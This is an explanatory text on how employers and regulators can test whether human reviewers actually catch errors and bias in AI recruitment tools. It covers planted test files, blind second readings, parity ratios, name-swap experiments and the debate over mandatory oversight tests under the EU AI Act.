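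Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as signal detection, the task of picking out the cases that call for action. The theory separates how well people tell the cases apart from how much evidence they want before acting. On the standard measure of the first, where 0 means guessing, B scores 1.24 and A scores 0.85. B is better at recognising wrong recommendations but more hesitant to override them. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if B overrode freely enough to reject as many right recommendations as A does, B would catch about 41% of the errors. B may need encouragement to override more often, while A needs to learn which scores to leave alone.

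Checking whether accuracy rose takes much less work than calculating the catch rate. The employer only has to reread the 20 decisions that B overrode, because the rest would have been the same without B. To calculate the catch rate, the employer would also have to find the 135 errors that B accepted among the other 980 files. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), accordingly treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation.

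### Time and click logs

The logs that reveal overloaded reviewers are also the easiest way to test a review. They can prove that nobody read a file, but not that a review was good.

The employer also needs to know how long a proper review takes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests finding out by going through the process several times with the reviewers, using made-up data if necessary.

A reviewer who knows about the timer can beat it by opening a file and answering emails for three minutes. A minimum time per file makes this worse because it rewards waiting.

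### Planted test files

A planted test file is a case with a recommendation known to be wrong, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends repeating such tests and compares them to mystery shopping, in which pretend customers check on a shop's staff. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the British regulator ICO, lists the same exercise as an option.

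An employer could take an old application from an obviously suitable nurse, change the identifying details and give it a low score, such as 31. It should also plant files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect result. Someone has to remove all the test files before the shortlist goes out and make sure the tool doesn't learn from them.

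Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate, but small tests give imprecise estimates. If a team catches 10 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. Catching 40 of 160 would narrow the interval to about 19% to 32%. Dividing the files among several reviewers reduces the work for each, but if the reviewers differ a lot in skill, the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals.

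The kind of error used in a test matters as much as the number. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of glaring mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 45%. If only a tenth of the tool's real mistakes are glaring, the rate in daily work is 17%. An employer can therefore inflate the test result by planting absurd scores. To get an honest result, it should copy mistakes that the tool has actually made.

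Reviewers can also warn each other, or become unusually careful for a week after they spot a planted file. AESIA is concerned that forcing errors in live work puts real applicants at risk. Running the test on a closed vacancy avoids that risk, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. An employer can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some files are tests, without saying which, and by reporting results for the team as a whole.

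### Blind second readings

The blind second reading in the shortlist procedure also tests the first reader, if it includes files on which the first reader agreed with the tool.

The result shows how consistent reviewers are, but the raw agreement figure overstates their consistency. Two people who each reject 85% of applicants at random will still agree on about 75% of files, so agreement of 80% is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

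The two readers may disagree because the first followed a bad score, the second misjudged the CV, or the job criteria are vague. To isolate the tool's influence, the employer can randomly choose which second readers see the score. If those who see it agree with the tool far more often than those who don't, the scores are changing their decisions.

Second readings are easy to game when colleagues know each other. A second reader who receives only disputed files knows that something is wrong with each one, and a second reader who works with the first may prefer not to find mistakes. *Human review* also calls for a process to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if one reviewer has made serious mistakes.

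### The person, the AI and both together

The most complete test compares the decisions of reviewers alone, the tool alone, and reviewers using the tool, on files with known answers. The employer can randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the tool, or have each reviewer judge a file before and after seeing the recommendation.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this two-step method. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that recording the person's own judgement makes it possible to compare the result with that of the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two.

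Suppose a reviewer works through 200 files in this way. The reviewer's first judgement is right for 144 of them, and the tool is right for 170.

| First judgement | Tool | Files | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 122 | 122 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 22 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **200** | **163** |

The final decisions are right 81.5% of the time, compared with 72% for the reviewer alone and 85% for the tool alone. A reviewer who always knew when to follow the tool and when to keep their own judgment would be right 96% of the time.

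*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures. The first is how often the reviewer switches to the tool's answer when only the tool was right, which happened in 30 of 48 files (63%). The second is how often the reviewer keeps their own answer when only the reviewer was right, which happened in 11 of 22 files (50%).

Simpler figures do not show this. The reviewer switched to the tool's answer in 41 of the 70 files where the two had disagreed. If all 41 changes had been improvements, that rate would have been the same, but the reviewer's final accuracy would have been 92.5%. Counting every tool error the reviewer accepted as over-reliance is also misleading, because the reviewer had already misjudged eight of the files with accepted errors before seeing the tool's answer.

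Raees and Papangelis also caution against substituting trust for these measures, because people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Employers have good reason to run their own tests too, since 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used laypeople or online workers as participants, and about a third simulated the AI.

A vendor can bias the comparison by using files on which it trained the tool, and an employer can bias it by testing its best reviewers when their workload is light. The two-step result also applies only to reviewers who, in their daily work, judge each file before seeing the score. Those who normally see the score straight away may rely on it more.

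### Parity ratios before and after review

This test needs each applicant's group membership, the tool's recommendations and the final decisions. Comparing the parity ratio before and after review shows whether reviewers narrowed or widened the gap in selection rates between groups.

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply. The tool recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women, a ratio of 0.67. After review, 56 men and 44 women get interviews, which raises the ratio to 0.79. The reviewers moved the result in the right direction, but they changed only eight decisions, and the ratios don't show whether the four added women were better candidates than the four men they replaced.

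The numbers are also noisy. With 100 people selected out of 800, a ratio of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.97. The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to monitor them for bias, including through monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Monthly checks can reveal a sudden change, but most employers will have to pool data from several months or vacancies before they can draw conclusions about their reviewers.

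The easiest way to manipulate this test is to choose where to start counting. If managers interview half of the men and half of the women whom the tool recommends, their own step has a ratio of 1, but the imbalance in the tool's recommendations carries over to the interviews. The employer should therefore count from the full pool of applicants. A reviewer can also fix the ratio at the last minute by adding a few women without reading their files, but this leaves the tool's mistakes about everyone else uncorrected.

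### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these tests require knowing which recommendations were wrong. Employers can rarely be certain of this in hiring, so they have to choose a substitute measure.

A panel of experienced people can judge each file independently, with the majority view counting as correct. This is quick and works for rejected applicants as well as successful ones, but the panel may be less accurate than the tool. Suppose each of three panellists is right 72% of the time, like Dell'Acqua's recruiters without AI, and their errors are unrelated. Their majority view will be right about 81% of the time. It will disagree with a tool that is right 85% of the time on about 28% of files, and will be wrong in 57% of those cases. The employer would conclude that the tool is only 72% accurate and would reward reviewers for overriding correct recommendations.

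Panellists also make some of the same errors. If they all undervalue a foreign degree, for example, their agreement shows only that they share a prejudice. Panels are most useful for clear cases, such as a planted file in which an applicant plainly meets every requirement.

Job performance is closer to what the employer wants to measure, but the employer only sees it for people it hires. Because of this selective labels problem, the employer can't tell whether the tool rejected good candidates unless it also hires some of the people the tool rejected. Managers' ratings can also be biased, and a good worker may do badly under a poor supervisor. The vendor may have replaced the model by the time two years of results are available. Interview results are available sooner, and the employer can use them if the interviewers don't know what the tool recommended.

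An employer can test reviewers without deciding which candidates are suitable by using CVs that are identical except for the name. If a CV gets through as Michael's but not as Mehmet's, at least one of the decisions depended on something other than the qualifications. Suppose an employer sends the two versions of each of 200 CVs to different, randomly chosen reviewers, and 24 CVs get through only with the German name and 10 only with the Turkish one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of discrimination.

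A reviewer who rejects every good applicant, whatever the name, still passes this test. Names can also suggest age or social class, and reviewers who notice the same CV twice will realise they are being tested. The result covers only the groups that the employer chose to test.

The same method tests for automation bias if the employer changes the score instead of the name. Some reviewers see old CVs, half with a score of 80 and half with 40, and other reviewers see the same CVs with the scores swapped. If 70% get through with the high score and 30% with the low one, the score alone has moved the outcome by 40 percentage points. The employer doesn't need to know the right decision for each CV here either. But the test measures how much the score influences reviewers, not whether they are wrong to follow it, so a large effect is alarming only if the tool isn't very accurate.

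Because no substitute covers both kinds of fault, it makes sense to combine several. Clear planted cases can test for mistakes about ability, changed names can test for unequal treatment, and later performance can serve as a slow check on both.

### Checklists or experiments

An authority checking whether a company complies with Article 14 faces the same choice between evidence that is easy to collect and evidence that is good. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ends of a scale.

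At one end of the range of tests, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been told about their tendency to trust AI too much, have had adequate training, and have a stop button. This is efficient, but an employer can pass every check even if its reviewers catch none of the AI's mistakes. The list also has no clear limit, since an auditor might ask about reviewers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else.

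One way to test the review is to have the reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers could also compare several ways of arranging the review. This produces real evidence, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

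Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, using an empirical test when the checklist result isn't clear enough. But a bad review can produce a clear checklist result. An employer with complete training records and reviewers who approve everything would never reach the empirical test. Running a small set of planted files for every employer that uses the tool on a large scale would be a better way to decide who needs a full study.

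They also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. Vague rules may also lead small firms to avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply. Some requirements have no clear test. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at the same time.

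The draft European standard on human oversight may close some of this gap, though it doesn't yet give providers a legal presumption of compliance. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias" in its contents. This clause is separate from the one on awareness of the bias, so the drafters evidently don't think telling people about it is enough. Requiring a test would go further than the wording of Article 14.

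But the clause takes up less than a page, since it and the first clause of the next topic both start on page 21. That leaves little room for a full protocol with sample sizes and pass marks, so vendors may have considerable freedom in designing their test.

### Should employers have to prove that review works?

Ben Green (2021) thinks an unproven review can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people often can't do what oversight policies expect of them, but that the policies still make flawed tools look safe to adopt. Vendors and public agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm the tools cause.

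The argument applies well to hiring. Suppose a vendor sells a ranking tool that it knows is unreliable for people with career breaks, and reassures buyers that a recruiter always makes the decision. The employer accepts the tool because of the recruiter, and the recruiter trusts it because the employer bought it. If nobody reviewed the rankings, someone would have to defend the tool on its own merits. An employer can ask itself whether it would use the tool without reviewers. If it wouldn't, its case for using the tool depends on the reviewers, so it needs evidence that their review works.

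Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to adopt the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using it and show that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, including laboratory tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. A private employer has no equivalent of that last step. It could show the evidence to its workers' representatives, but they can't speak for applicants.

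While the AI Act was still a proposal, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) similarly called for a mandatory test of whether people can judge a high-risk system's advice and overrule it when necessary. The test would be part of the conformity assessment, which a provider completes before selling the system. In its simplest form, it would compare actual results under human oversight with the results that would have followed without intervention, counting both bad advice that people failed to correct and good advice that they overruled.

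Walter presents this as an alternative to Green, whom he cites for the view that human oversight should be abandoned altogether. Green's proposal allows oversight that evidence supports, so the two disagree less than Walter suggests. Walter does put more weight than Green on cases where oversight succeeds, citing a study of real decisions in which people overruled many erroneous algorithmic recommendations.

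He also reports his own experiment with Biermann and Horton, in which participants who received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm were more likely to recognise the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. A test therefore has to measure decisions, because an employer that only asks reviewers whether they can spot the tool's bias might pass people who still can't correct it.

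In an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter went further and called for randomised controlled trials. When oversight fails, the policy brief would limit or prohibit it, while the article would stop anyone from using the system in its current form if it has biases that people can't prevent. In hiring, the first remedy would leave the decision to the algorithm alone, which Article 22 of the GDPR would often forbid. Dropping the reviewers makes sense only if the tool is good enough without them. Otherwise, the tool has to be withdrawn or the review has to change.

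### What testing costs and what the law demands

The first objection to compulsory tests is the time they take. A test with 40 planted errors and 40 correct controls takes 20 hours to prepare, at 15 minutes per file, and four hours to review, at three minutes per file. A company that screens 50,000 applicants a year can easily spare that time. A firm with 31 applicants for its only vacancy can't hide 80 test files among them, but it has time to read every application instead.

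Vendors could spread the cost of testing by running one large study for all their customers. But a study showing that reviewers can catch the tool's mistakes under decent conditions wouldn't show that they do so at a company that gives them ten seconds per file, so each employer would still need a small test of its own.

The second objection is that the AI Act doesn't state such a duty. Lawmakers did not add Walter's test to Article 14, and neither that article nor Article 26 sets a minimum catch rate. An authority would therefore struggle to penalise an employer just for never planting a test file, and a company could fairly complain if an auditor invented a pass mark after the event.

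That is a good argument against fines without clear rules, but it gives employers little reason not to test. An employer that tells applicants and courts that people check its tool is making a factual claim, and Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show what its staff had contributed. Testing carries a legal risk, however, because a poor result proves that the employer knew about the problem. Ignoring it would look much worse than never having tested, so the employer should decide beforehand what it will do if reviewers fail.

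*Human review* tells organisations to set the sample size, target accuracy and tolerance in advance, and suggests having a fallback ready in case reviewers find a serious fault in the system. The employer whose team caught 10 of 40 planted errors might have set a minimum of 20. Because the team fell short, the employer would send the rejections from the current vacancy to a second reader who can't see the scores, and find out whether the missed errors were mostly of one kind. If the team did no better in the next test, the employer would stop using the tool to reject people.
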